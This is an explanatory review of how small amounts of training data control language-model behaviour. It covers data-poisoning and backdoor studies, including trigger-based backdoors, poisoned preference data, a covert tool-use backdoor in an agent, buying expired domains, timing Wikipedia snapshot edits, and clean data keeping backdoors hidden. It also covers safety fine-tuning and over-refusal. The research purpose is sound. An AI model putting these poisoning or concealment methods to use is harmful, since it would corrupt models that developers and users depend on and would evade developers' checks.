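# How small fractions of training data come to control particular behaviours

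## How a small part of the data can control a behaviour

A language model is a computer program that learns from examples to predict the next piece of a text. Developers assemble these examples, called the *training mixture*, from sources such as web pages, code and sample conversations. A part that makes up a few percent of the mixture, or a few millionths, can determine how the model answers one particular kind of request while leaving the rest of its behaviour largely unchanged.

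Developers use this when they add a few hundred *safety examples*, each a harmful request paired with a refusal or another safe answer, to a large set of ordinary instructions. Attackers use it by slipping *poisoned examples*, which teach an unwanted behaviour, into the data. These can create a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain feature, called the *trigger*.

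For years, researchers mostly expressed the amount of data needed to control a behaviour as a percentage of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents were enough in models of very different sizes, even though the largest models trained on over twenty times more clean text than the smallest. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, reported poisons that grow stronger when clean examples surround them, which neither a percentage nor a count would predict. Much of this depends on what the small part has in common with the rest of the data, and a model with only two adjustable numbers is enough to show why.

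### Stages, steps and mixtures

Developers train a model in stages. *Pretraining*, the first and by far the longest, uses general text. *Midtraining*, a shorter stage at the end of pretraining, uses selected data. *Fine-tuning* follows, using a smaller set of examples of the desired answers, and then *preference training*, using judgements of which of two answers is better. Many developers finish with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

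Each training stage uses much less data than the one before. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the data for a family of models. It comprises about 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining text (a token is a word or a piece of one), then 100 billion tokens for midtraining. For a related model, *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) lists an instruction set of 2.15 million examples, or 3.4 billion tokens, and about 260,000 preference examples.

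The basic operation of training is the *gradient step*. The computer takes a batch of examples and calculates the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next. The *loss* is a number that is large when that probability is low. The computer then calculates how a small change in each of the model's parameters (its billions of adjustable numbers) would alter the loss, and moves them all slightly in the direction that lowers it. The *learning rate* sets how far they move. The smaller Olmo 3 model processed 4 million tokens per step, so its pretraining took between 1.4 and 1.5 million steps.

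Now split the mixture in two. Call the large part *P* and the small part *Q*, and let *e* be the fraction that belongs to *Q*. The mixture is then

(1 − *e*)*P* + *eQ*

An example drawn at random comes from *Q* with probability *e*, and from *P* otherwise. The average loss is therefore (1 − *e*) times the average loss on *P* plus *e* times the average loss on *Q*, and the average gradient is weighted the same way.

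Even if *Q* supplies only a millionth of the gradient in this formula, it can have far more than a millionth of the influence. Its influence would be about that small if *P* and *Q* pushed every parameter in opposite directions, but there may be some direction in which the gradient on *P* is zero. In that direction *Q* supplies the whole gradient, and a small *e* slows the movement without changing where it ends up.

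### Four measures of dose

The amount of data that controls a behaviour can be measured in at least four ways: the fraction of examples, the fraction of tokens, the number of examples, and the number of gradient steps whose batch contains at least one of those examples. These measures can differ by several orders of magnitude.

The 250 poisoned documents in the experiments of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 tokens in all. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, which is 12 billion tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 260 billion for one with 13 billion. The same documents therefore made up 0.0035% of the smaller model's training data and 0.00016% of the larger model's. The fraction would change much more if the documents were moved to another training stage. The same 420,000 tokens would be about 0.000007% of the Olmo 3 pretraining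 text, 0.0004% of its midtraining text and 0.012% of the Olmo Hybrid instruction set.

A subset's share of the examples can also differ from its share of the tokens, because examples differ in length. *Olmo Hybrid* describes a second fine-tuning set, for a model that writes out its reasoning, with 2.9 million examples and 47.6 billion tokens. Its examples are about ten times as long on average as those in the instruction set. A thousand short refusals would be 0.05% of the instruction examples and 0.03% of the reasoning examples, but their share of the tokens would be fourteen times smaller in the reasoning set.

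The number of training steps that include a poisoned document depends on the batch size. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports a pretraining run of 100,000 steps with 2,097,152 tokens each, or about 210 billion tokens in total. If someone scattered 250 poisoned documents of 1,680 tokens each at random through such a run, nearly every one would land in a different batch. About 250 steps, or 0.25% of the total, would then contain a poisoned document, although the documents would make up only 0.0002% of the tokens. Each document would be 0.08% of the text in its batch.

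In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) mixed between 100 and 2,000 safety examples into 20,000 ordinary instructions and described the useful amount as "just 3%", or a few hundred. For instance, 600 safety examples make up 2.9% of the combined data (600 / 20,600). They trained on batches of 128 examples and went through the data four times, which takes about 644 steps with 600 safety examples. An average batch then contains nearly four safety examples, and only about one batch in forty contains none. If there are only 100 safety examples in the data, roughly half the batches contain none.

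| Small part | Fraction | Count | Steps that contain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 documents in 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% of tokens | 250 | at most 250 |
| 250 documents in 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% of tokens | 250 | at most 250 |
| 600 safety examples with 20,000 instructions | 2.9% of examples | 600 | about 630 of 644 |
| 100 safety examples with 20,000 instructions | 0.5% of examples | 100 | about 300 of 628 |

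(The step numbers for safety examples are upper limits, since Bianchi and colleagues kept the best checkpoint from each run, which need not be the last.)

The 600 safety examples are a fraction of their training data more than ten thousand times larger than the 250 documents are of the biggest mixture, but the two are within a factor of three when measured by count or by training steps. The comparison is loose because the behaviours, models and learning rates all differ, but it suggests that the two cases are more similar than the percentages indicate.

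The number of poisoned examples needed can also depend on how they are spread across batches. Souly and colleagues trained a model on batches that were 10%, 25% or 50% poisoned, and found that the denser batches required more poisoned examples for the same effect. They tentatively suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on the poison. Fifty poisoned examples in one batch all contribute to a single step, so the model's parameters don't change between one example and the next. This hardly matters in a realistic attack on pretraining, where poisoned documents are rare enough to fall in separate batches and the number of documents is therefore about the same as the number of steps.

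### A model with two parameters

The following illustrative model can be solved by hand, but it does not describe a real network.

Let *p* be the probability that the model shows some behaviour, such as refusing or switching language. Its *log-odds* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)): zero means an even chance, −4.6 means about 1% and +4.6 about 99%. Suppose that

log-odds of the behaviour = *b* + *w* · *t*

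where *t* is 1 if the trigger is present in the prompt and 0 if it is absent. The parameter *b* sets how common the behaviour is on ordinary prompts, and *w* is the extra push from the trigger. Let *y* be 1 for a training example that shows the behaviour and 0 for a *clean example*, which does not. With the usual loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct outcome) and a learning rate *r*, a gradient step on one example makes these changes:

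change in *b* = *r* · (*y* − *p*)

change in *w* = *r* · (*y* − *p*) · *t*

Clean examples have *t* = 0, so the second line is zero for all of them, and *w* stays the same no matter how many there are.

In the first case, the small part has no distinguishing feature. Every example has *t* = 0, and a fraction *e* of them show the behaviour more or less at random. Training can then change only *b*, which stops changing, on average, when *p* equals the average of *y*, which is *e*. The fitted model therefore shows the behaviour at rate *e*. If 3% of the examples were refusals with nothing to mark them out, the model would refuse 3% of all requests, including sensible ones. At 0.00016%, it would show the behaviour about once in 600,000 answers. In this case the fraction alone sets the rate, so adding clean data dilutes the effect.

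Now give the small part a trigger. Write *p*₀ for the probability of the behaviour without the trigger and *p*₁ for the probability with it. The average loss is

−(1 − *e*) · ln(1 − *p*₀) − *e* · ln(*p*₁)

Since *w* affects only *p*₁, training can set the two probabilities separately. For every value of *e* above zero, the loss falls towards zero as *p*₀ approaches 0 and *p*₁ approaches 1. The best-fitting model therefore shows the behaviour almost always with the trigger and almost never without it, whether the poison is half of the data or a millionth.

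*e* does affect how long this takes. Each example drawn from the mixture moves *w* by *r* · *e* · (1 − *p*₁) on average. Over a training run of *N* examples, *e* appears only in the product *eN*, which is the count.

Suppose clean data holds *b* at −5, so the behaviour appears on 0.7% of ordinary prompts, and *r* is 0.1. The trigger then produces the behaviour 2% of the time after 10 poisoned examples, 11% after 30, 50% after 60, 79% after 100 and 90% after about 160. A plot of behaviour against the amount of data that teaches it is called a *dose-response curve*, and this one is S-shaped. The rate rises very little at low counts, so an experimenter who tested only 10 examples would conclude that the poison does not work. With more examples, the rate climbs quickly and then levels off.

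The amount of clean data does matter slightly, because more of it drives *b* lower and *w* then has further to climb. But *b* falls only with the logarithm of the clean data. A hundredfold increase lowers it by about 4.6, which in this example costs the attacker 46 more poisoned examples. So the model predicts a nearly constant count, not an exactly constant one. When Souly and colleagues fitted formulas to their own results, they found an even weaker dependence: in fine-tuning the required count grew roughly as the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, and in pretraining they found no dependence at all. (They warn that many formulas would fit the same points.)

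The two-parameter model correctly predicts that a lower learning rate requires more poisoned examples, but it greatly overestimates the increase. In the two-parameter model, a learning rate sixteen times lower requires sixteen times as many examples. When Souly and colleagues lowered the learning rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, by that factor, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose 4.5-fold, from 20 to 90.

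### What the two parameters correspond to

In a simple enough classifier, *w* can be seen directly. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) plotted the weights of linear image classifiers before and after poisoning, and the poisoned classifiers had larger weights in the corner of the image that contained the trigger.

We can't identify *w* as directly in a language model, but the model's behaviour shows the separate roles of *w* and *b*. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 runs fine-tuning Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with a backdoor that makes an agent covertly use a software tool. The runs varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and, separately, the number of clean examples from 795 to 3,181. A run counted as successful if the *attack success rate*, the percentage of test prompts on which the model shows the attacker's intended behaviour, reached 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned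 examples succeeded, however many clean examples it used, and success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. Success showed no steady trend as the poisoned fraction increased.

Clean data had a different effect, which corresponds to *b* in the model. Poisoned examples raise *b* along with *w*, and clean examples bring *b* back down. Among the 36 successful runs with at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 showed the behaviour on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger. So clean data kept the backdoor hidden, which does not help a defender. The threshold here is also several times the 250 documents of the pretraining experiments. The number of poisoned examples needed may be stable across dataset sizes and still vary a lot between behaviours and training methods.

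*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) had already proved the central point for classifiers whose clean inputs are always zero on some features, which is a more general form of the condition *t* = 0. A backdoor that uses such a feature succeeds once the number of poisoned examples is large enough, however small a fraction of the data they are. But the number that the proof requires grows with the complexity of the family of classifiers, so for a network with billions of parameters it would be too large to be useful. The theorem explains why the fraction can be so small, but not why a number as small as 250 is enough.

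In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025), Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues proved that a single poisoned example can guarantee a backdoor in linear models and simple feed-forward networks. They also showed that if the clean data never vary in the poisoned direction, the poisoned linear model behaves identically to the unpoisoned one on all clean data. They did not study whether a data filter would notice the single example.

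Safety examples fit the same scheme, with no attacker and no secret phrase. Here the distinguishing feature is that the request is harmful. Bianchi and colleagues note that existing fine-tuning sets contain little safety data, so *t* is 0 for nearly all ordinary instructions, and twenty thousand recipes, summaries and poems do little to teach the model how to answer a request for help with a burglary. Without safety examples, their model gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions they checked by hand. Because few other examples affect how the model answers harmful requests, a few hundred refusals can change those answers while the model goes on answering everything else.

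An attacker can choose a trigger that is absent from clean data, but a developer has to rely on the language model to recognise harmful requests as a category, including ones worded differently from any in the training set. The feature *t* is therefore much vaguer in the developer's case, which leads to the first of the model's omissions.

### What the model leaves out

*Shared features.* Real prompts resemble each other by degrees, whereas in the model the trigger is either present or absent. "How can I kill weeds?" shares the verb "kill" with requests that should be refused, so a model trained on many safety examples may refuse it too. Refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one is called *over-refusal*. Similarly, Souly and colleagues found that concentrated poisoning made a backdoored model respond somewhat to phrases that only resembled the trigger, until further training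 on clean data sharpened the distinction.

When clean data contain some of the feature, they also move *w*, and the fraction matters again. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) solves a small case exactly. In its model, the clean inputs vary at random in the trigger's direction, so a large weight there reduces accuracy on clean data. If the classifier's internal features are fixed, an attacker who poisons a hundred times fewer examples must make the trigger ten times stronger. If the classifier adapts its features during training, as modern networks do, the trigger only has to be about three times stronger. The loss of accuracy on clean inputs shrinks with the square of the poisoned fraction, so when the fraction is small, a test on clean inputs shows almost no sign of the poisoning.

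The model has a spare parameter for the trigger. A learner without one would have to give up accuracy elsewhere to fit the poison. Manoj and Blum define a *memorization capacity*, roughly the number of irrelevant groups of inputs to which a learner can assign arbitrary labels while still classifying ordinary data correctly, and show that some learning problems cannot be successfully backdoored at all. Large language models memorise a great deal of incidental text, so limited capacity probably doesn't protect them much.

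*Regularisation.* Training methods often hold parameters near zero or near their starting values. With a penalty of (*k*/2) · *w*² added to the average loss, *w* settles where *e* · (1 − *p*₁) = *k* · *w*. If *e* is tiny compared with *k*, *w* stays tiny too, and the attack fails even when the number of poisoned examples is large. A penalty also affects which feature becomes linked to the behaviour. In the regression model that Clarke and colleagues propose, poisoned and clean examples share a task but differ in the trigger. With poisoned examples alone, the penalty favours linking the behaviour to the task. Adding contrasting clean examples shifts the link to the trigger. The two-parameter model cannot reproduce this because it has no task feature.

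The order of the training data matters because clean examples that come after the poisoned ones can weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning and followed them with clean ones, the attack success rate eventually fell almost to zero. This would not happen if clean examples never moved *w*, but real networks use the same parameters for many purposes, so training on ordinary text disturbs *w* a little at every step. Poisoned examples spread evenly through the data keep reversing these changes, which they cannot do if they all come first.

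## 2012 to 2024: Poisoning measured as a percentage

Statisticians measured bad data as a share of the whole long before anyone trained a language model. Robust statistics is the study of estimates that stay accurate when some of the data are wrong, and since the 1960s it has relied heavily on Peter Huber's contamination model. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) describes this model as the mixture formula from the previous section, (1 − *e*)*P* + *eQ*, where *P* is the distribution the statistician wants to learn about and *Q* is an arbitrary source of outliers.

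In Huber's setting, the fraction of bad data does determine the outcome. Suppose someone measures a length many times, with errors that follow a bell curve, and a faulty instrument produces 1% of the readings, all of them far too high. The average is useless here, since one wild reading can move it any distance. The median holds up much better. The bad readings raise it by only about 0.013 standard deviations, to the point that 50.5% of the good readings lie below. But this error does not shrink as more data arrive from the same source, and from about 10,000 readings onwards it is larger than the median's ordinary random error. A constant contaminated fraction therefore makes *consistent* estimation impossible, meaning estimation whose error goes to zero as the data grow. If the faulty instrument had instead produced exactly 100 readings and then broken down, their effect on the median would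 have faded as good readings accumulated.

The length in this example corresponds to *b* in the two-parameter model, because it is a single number that all the data help to estimate. Nothing in the example corresponds to *w*, because no quantity is estimated from the faulty readings alone.

### Attacks on a whole classifier

Early attacks on machine learning mostly aimed to make a model's results worse overall. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) attacked classifiers that separate two classes with the widest possible margin. Only the training examples near the boundary, or on the wrong side of it, determine where it runs, so one well-placed example can move it a long way. To find such an example, they copied a training image, gave it the wrong label and altered it step by step in the direction that most increased the classifier's errors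 on separate validation images. They recalculated the boundary after each step.

They tested this on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images. Adding a single attack image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. They assumed the attacker knew the training data, which they called unrealistic but useful as a worst case. The added image can be described as a count of one or as just under 1% of the training data, and the experiment gives no reason to prefer either description. When they added more images, they plotted the error against the percentage of attack points, and the error rose steadily.

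A percentage was a sensible measure for this kind of attack, because clean examples counteract the effect of poisoned ones on the decision boundary. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) reported that adding 3% poisoned data to a set of film reviews raised a sentiment classifier's error from 12% to 23%, even though the defender removed outliers before training. The same kind of simple defence protected two image datasets. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) reported that placing the poisoned points close together evaded some anomaly detectors. With 3% poisoned data, the error rose from 12% to 29% on the film reviews and from 3% to 24% on a spam filter.

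In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) reached a similar conclusion from theory. They conjectured that if a task takes at least *n* clean examples to learn, no defence can tolerate more than a constant multiple of *N*/*n* poisoned examples in a training set of *N*, and they proved this for several simple tasks. A known defence shows where the ratio comes from. It splits the data into *N*/*n* parts, each just large enough to train an accurate model, and has the resulting models vote. A poisoned example can affect only the part that contains it, so an attacker needs roughly half as many poisoned examples as there are parts to change the outcome. If the dataset doubles, the tolerable number of poisoned examples also doubles, so the tolerable fraction stays at about 1/*n*.

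Although this seems to contradict the two-parameter model, in which the count matters and the fraction hardly does, the two are mostly compatible for backdoors. One task that Wang and colleagues analysed has *m* unrelated inputs whose labels a learner can only memorise. Each input appears about *N*/*m* times in the data, and the attacker has to outweigh those appearances. An input with a secret trigger never appears in clean data, so the attacker has nothing to outweigh. The learner cannot learn the right answer for that input from any number of clean examples, so *N*/*n* falls towards zero however large *N* becomes. The conjecture also concerns the best possible defence, whereas most of the experiments below use ordinary training with no defence.

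### Backdoors in image classifiers

In 2017 two groups changed the attacker's goal. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) wanted a network that would pass every test its owner was likely to run but fail whenever the attacker chose. They contrasted this with an earlier attack in which poisoning 10% of the data made a network misclassify a chosen class of inputs 99% of the time, which an ordinary accuracy test would expose.

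Their own attack added copies of handwritten digits with a small bright mark in one corner and a false label. They first checked that this corner was dark in all the unmarked images, so the mark met the condition *t* = 0 exactly. They tried all 90 pairs of true and false labels. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, while the network gave the attacker's label to at least 99.9% of marked images. In a variant that labelled each marked digit as the next one, some first-layer filters appeared to serve only to detect the mark, which is about as close as one can get to seeing *w* in a neural network.

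Gu and colleagues still plotted the amount of poisoned data as a fraction. They reported that the attack succeeded "even if backdoored images represent only 10% of the training dataset", or roughly 6,000 images in this dataset of 60,000.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, objected that most earlier work gave the attacker a large share of the training data, such as 20%, which is impractical when the training set is large. They showed that far less was enough by attacking a face recognition system whose dataset had about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. Adding five slightly noisy copies of one person's photograph, labelled as someone else, made the system mistake the first person for the second in all ten repetitions of the experiment. A broader backdoor, which worked for anyone wearing a particular pair of glasses,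 needed 57 images and succeeded around 90% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary faces stayed close to the clean system's 97.8%.

The number of poisoned images needed varied greatly with the trigger. When Chen and colleagues blended the glasses only faintly into the images, 57 of them still gave over 90% success with one pair of glasses but about 7% with another, which needed around ten times as many.

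The doses in these experiments were 57, 115, 230, 577 and 1,154 images. These are 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and 1% of the 115,470 images drawn in each pass of training, rounded down. So although Chen and colleagues made their argument in numbers of images, they seem to have chosen their doses as percentages.

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues wrote that the percentage of data an attacker can modify was the field's standard measure but "not a useful metric for comparisons". They held the poisoned fraction at 1% and varied the size of the dataset, so the number of poisoned images grew in proportion. The attacks' success rates changed with dataset size, which would not have happened if the fraction alone determined success. The changes followed no consistent trend across attacks, and for two of the attacks, which one worked better depended on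 the size of the dataset.

This result is evidence against measuring poisoning as a fraction of the training data, but it does not show that the number of poisoned examples is a better measure, since increasing that number did not reliably make the attacks more successful either. Many of the attacks in the study also differ from an ordinary backdoor. Some try to get one specific image misclassified without any trigger, and all of them disguise the poison as correctly labelled pictures, which makes it weaker. Details such as the optimiser, the network design and routine image cropping changed the success rates by tens of percentage points.

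### Three hundred pairs among three million

Models that learn from captioned images gave the first strong sign that the number of poisoned examples an attack needs might stay fixed as the training data grows. In *contrastive learning*, one network turns each image into a list of numbers and another does the same for each caption. Training moves the two lists closer together for matching pairs and further apart for mismatched ones. The data come from the web with little or no human review. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) retrained CLIP, the best-known model of this type, on three million image-caption pairs that included poisoned examples.

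Their backdoor was a small patch on the image. Each poisoned pair combined a patched image with a caption about a subject the attacker chose, so that the model would learn to associate the patch with that subject. With 300 poisoned pairs, or 0.01% of the data, the attack worked in about half of the trials. Testing just three doses this way took around 10,000 hours of GPU time, so for the rest of the study they used an indicator that required less computation. It compares how similar the model's representations of two patched images are with how similar its representations of two ordinary images are. Pairs of ordinary images had a similarity of about 0.1. After poisoning at 0.01%, pairs of patched images reached 0.78, about five standard deviations higher.

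Carlini and Terzis then held the number of poisoned pairs fixed and changed the amount of clean data, training eight models for each setting. With 300 poisoned pairs, the backdoor was equally strong in datasets of 50,000 pairs and of three million, although the poisoned fraction fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 poisoned pairs, it was just as strong up to about a million pairs but weaker at two and three million. They called the result surprising and suggested that once a model has trained on enough poisoned samples, the dataset can grow without weakening the attack.

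The number of training steps that contain poison does not explain the result any better than the fraction does, because both changed with the size of the dataset. The only measure of dose that stayed the same was the number of poisoned pairs, at 300. Every model was trained for 30 passes over its dataset in batches of 1,024. In the smallest dataset, there are about six poisoned pairs per batch, and nearly all of the roughly 1,500 steps contain some. In the largest, only about one batch in ten contains any, but there are so many more batches that around 8,500 steps contain poison.

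But a flat line is weaker evidence when the attack is already working as well as it can. In the smaller datasets, 75 poisoned pairs worked as well as 300, so 300 were more than the attack needed, and a modest weakening effect of clean data would not have shown. The decline at 75 pairs is therefore more informative than the flat line. The two-parameter model would predict this decline near the steep part of an S-shaped dose-response curve, where clean data lower *b* slightly and no surplus poison is left to compensate.

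Another result in the same study fits a constant count less well. The attacker wanted a single chosen image misclassified, with no patch. Three poisoned pairs among three million succeeded in 40% of trials. On a different dataset of 15 million pairs, the same fraction, 15 poisoned pairs, succeeded in only 20%. With 32 models per setting, the drop could be chance, and the two datasets differ in more than size. But if only the count mattered, five times as many poisoned pairs should have had a clear advantage.

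Carlini and Terzis give the doses in their summary as 0.01% and 0.0001% of a dataset, with the counts as examples, and they did not present their study as evidence against percentages. Forecasts depend heavily on whether the percentage or the count is held constant. OpenAI trained the original CLIP on about 400 million pairs, so an attacker would need about 40,000 poisoned pairs at 0.01%, but only a few hundred if the required count stayed constant.

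### Instruction data

Developers fine-tune language models on instructions collected from many contributors, which gives attackers new ways to insert poisoned data. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether poisoning the data for some tasks would affect a model's behaviour on others. They fine-tuned T5, an older family of Google models, on ten datasets for judging sentiment or toxicity, each with about 500 examples, and spread between 20 and 400 poisoned examples across five of them. The poisoned examples taught the model to give a positive verdict on any text that mentioned a certain name.

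The tests used 13 tasks that had not appeared in training, such as detecting threats or insults, and negative texts with the name inserted. With the larger numbers of poisoned examples, models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters wrongly judged nearly all of these texts to be positive, but their accuracy on ordinary text did not fall. In a further experiment, about 100 poisoned examples spread over 36 tasks made models produce useless output, often a single letter, on tasks that had not been poisoned. People usually quote the figure of 100 examples from this study, which was about 2% of the training data in the ten-dataset experiment.

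*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) covers two subtler behaviours, inserting chosen content into answers and refusing harmless requests. The poisoned share ranged from 1% to 10% of 5,200 examples, or 52 to 520 examples. Each poisoned example replaced a clean one, so the total stayed the same.

Researchers also looked at model size. With 100 poisoned examples, Wan and colleagues found that their 3-billion-parameter model made the intended error more than twice as often as one with 770 million parameters. Carlini and Terzis had seen a similar pattern in image models, where the backdoor never worked with one million parameters, worked erratically with five million and worked every time with 30 million. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested the effect more systematically by fine-tuning 23 models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters.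 Between 0.5% and 2% of their 5,000 training examples were harmful. Larger models generally learned the harmful behaviour more readily from the same data, but Google's Gemma 2 family showed the opposite pattern.

Larger models do not seem to need a larger dose of poisoned data, which makes sense if any large network has enough spare parameters to learn the trigger or topic. These results do not show how the dose depends on the amount of training data.

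### Preference data

The results for preference training looked quite different and were reassuring for a while. In the classic method, a *reward model* learns to predict which of two answers people will prefer, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers the reward model scores highly.

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tried to use this process to plant a secret word that would make a model comply with any harmful request. Their attacker added the word to harmful requests and marked the more harmful answer as the better one. Poisoning only 0.5% of the comparisons reduced the reward model's accuracy at spotting the more harmful answer from 75% to 44% when the word was present. But the language model trained with that reward model mostly remained safe until about 5% of the comparisons were poisoned.

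Several things could explain the gap. In fine-tuning, a poisoned example contains the answer the attacker wants, and each gradient step makes that answer more likely. An attacker who poisons preference data controls only which answers are marked as better. During reinforcement learning, the language model must generate a harmful answer itself before any reward can reinforce it, and a model that nearly always refuses will rarely do so. The number of opportunities also depends on how often the secret word appears in the requests used at that stage.

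The reward model's accuracy of 44%, which is close to chance, suggests a further reason. The model no longer reliably penalises harmful answers, but it does not reliably reward them either, so it gives the language model little consistent push in the attacker's direction. Making the reward model consistently prefer harmful answers takes more poison. Reinforcement learning also usually penalises moving far from the starting model, and a weak or erratic reward may not outweigh that penalty.

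The backdoor was also unusually broad. It had to work for every kind of harmful request, whereas Wan and colleagues taught a fixed verdict about a name. The clean comparisons also include many harmful requests, and they train the opposite response. In terms of the two-parameter model, the poison shares most of its features with clean data and differs only in the secret word.

*Direct preference optimisation* does without a reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons, by raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other one. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, reported that a backdoor could succeed against this method with as little as 0.5% of the data poisoned, compared with at least 4% for the classic method. That supports the idea that the reward model offers some protection, but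 the comparison is not quite fair, because they reached the lower figure by selecting the examples with the most influence on training.

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) ran a wider survey in *PoisonBench*, testing 21 models against attacks that either inserted chosen content or made answers worse in some respect, such as honesty. They found a log-linear relationship between the poisoned share and the strength of the effect, meaning a straight line when one of the two is plotted on a logarithmic scale. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. Given these results, the 5% figure is better treated as the result for one ambitious backdoor and one training method than as a general safety margin for preference data.

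These studies also don't show whether Rando and Tramèr's 5% reflects a required fraction of poisoned examples or a required number. Some of the explanations above suggest a fraction, since the share of requests with the secret word affects how often the model can happen to produce the rewarded behaviour. But a longer training run with a lower share would give it as many opportunities. Answering the question would require experiments with preference datasets of several sizes.

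### Pretraining data and the open web

Whether poisoned data is measured as a fraction or a count matters most in pretraining, because the amount of text is so large. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test of pretraining poisoning in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models with between 600 million and 7 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens each, followed by ordinary fine-tuning and preference training. They tried four attacks, which aimed to make the models produce gibberish on command, reveal the contents of a prompt, comply with harmful requests, or favour one product or claim over another. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, every attack except the harmful-request one measurably affected the finished models. The gibberish attack still worked at 0.001%.

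Poisoning 0.1% of a 100-billion-token training set takes 100 million tokens. For Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens, it would take 5.9 billion, which is more text than the English Wikipedia contains. Anyone who believed that an attack's success depends on the poisoned fraction could conclude that attacks were getting steadily harder as training sets grew.

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) investigated how much training data an outsider could actually alter. Large image datasets usually circulate as lists of web addresses. Some of the domains on those lists have expired, and whoever buys one controls what later users download from it. The researchers estimated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M for about $60. In LAION-400M, that is around 40,000 images. Carlini and Terzis had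 found that their backdoor worked half of the time at the same fraction.

Wikipedia's volunteers soon undo most vandalism, but many developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, which preserve any bad edit that is live when they are taken. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues estimated that an attacker who could predict the timing of a snapshot might get malicious edits into 6.5% of its articles. Before publishing, they warned the maintainers of the affected datasets and proposed low-overhead countermeasures.

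How alarming this is depends on whether the poison is measured as a percentage or a count. English Wikipedia has roughly 4 billion tokens. Even if an attacker replaced the entire text of 6.5% of its articles, the result would be about 0.004% of Olmo 3's pretraining text. That is more than Zhang and colleagues needed to make models produce gibberish, but far less than the 0.1% at which they tested the other attacks. The same 6.5% is over 400,000 articles, thousands of times more than the hundred or so examples that were enough in the instruction experiments.

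### One dataset size per experiment

Nearly all of these studies had enough data to plot a dose-response curve, but few could determine whether the effect depended on the fraction of poisoned examples or on their number. The number equals the fraction multiplied by the size of the dataset, so when the size is fixed, the curve has the same shape whichever one is plotted. Distinguishing between them requires at least two dataset sizes.

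| Experiment | Size of dataset | Poison | What varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biggio and colleagues | 100 images | 1 image or more | Amount of poison |
| Chen and colleagues | about 600,000 images | 5 to 1,154 images | Amount of poison, trigger |
| Schwarzschild and colleagues | several sizes | 1% throughout | Size and count together |
| Carlini and Terzis | 50,000 to 3 million pairs | 75 or 300 pairs | Size, at a fixed count |
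| Wan and colleagues | about 5,000 examples | 20 to 400 examples | Amount of poison, model |
| *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* | 5,200 examples | 52 to 520 examples | Amount of poison |
| Bowen and colleagues | 5,000 examples | 25 to 100 examples | Amount of poison, model |
| Zhang and colleagues | about 100 billion tokens | 0.001% to 0.1% of tokens | Amount of poison, model |

Zhang and colleagues came closest to the conditions developers work under, but they trained every model on the same number of tokens. Their largest and smallest models therefore saw the same number and the same fraction of poisoned documents. Developers usually train larger models on more text.

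The amount of compute required probably had a large influence on the choice of design. Varying the dataset size means training a new model for each combination of size and dose, and Carlini and Terzis needed about 100 GPU-hours to train each model on three million captioned images. Pretraining language models takes far more compute. Souly and colleagues did not report a pretraining experiment in which the clean text grew with the model while the number of poisoned documents stayed the same until October 2025.

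## 2021 to 2026: A few hundred safety examples in a large instruction set

While security researchers were studying poisoned data, developers were finding that small sets of good examples could also change how a model behaves. In 2021 Irene Solaiman and Christy Dennison of OpenAI described PALMS, a method for adapting a model to a chosen set of values. They wrote about 80 short texts that answered questions on sensitive subjects in line with those values, and used them to fine-tune several sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. Human raters found the fine-tuned models' answers closer to the chosen values, and larger models improved more.

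In 2023, Chunting Zhou and colleagues did something similar for general helpfulness. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, only 13 of which concerned safety. The resulting model, LIMA, still responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, though to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

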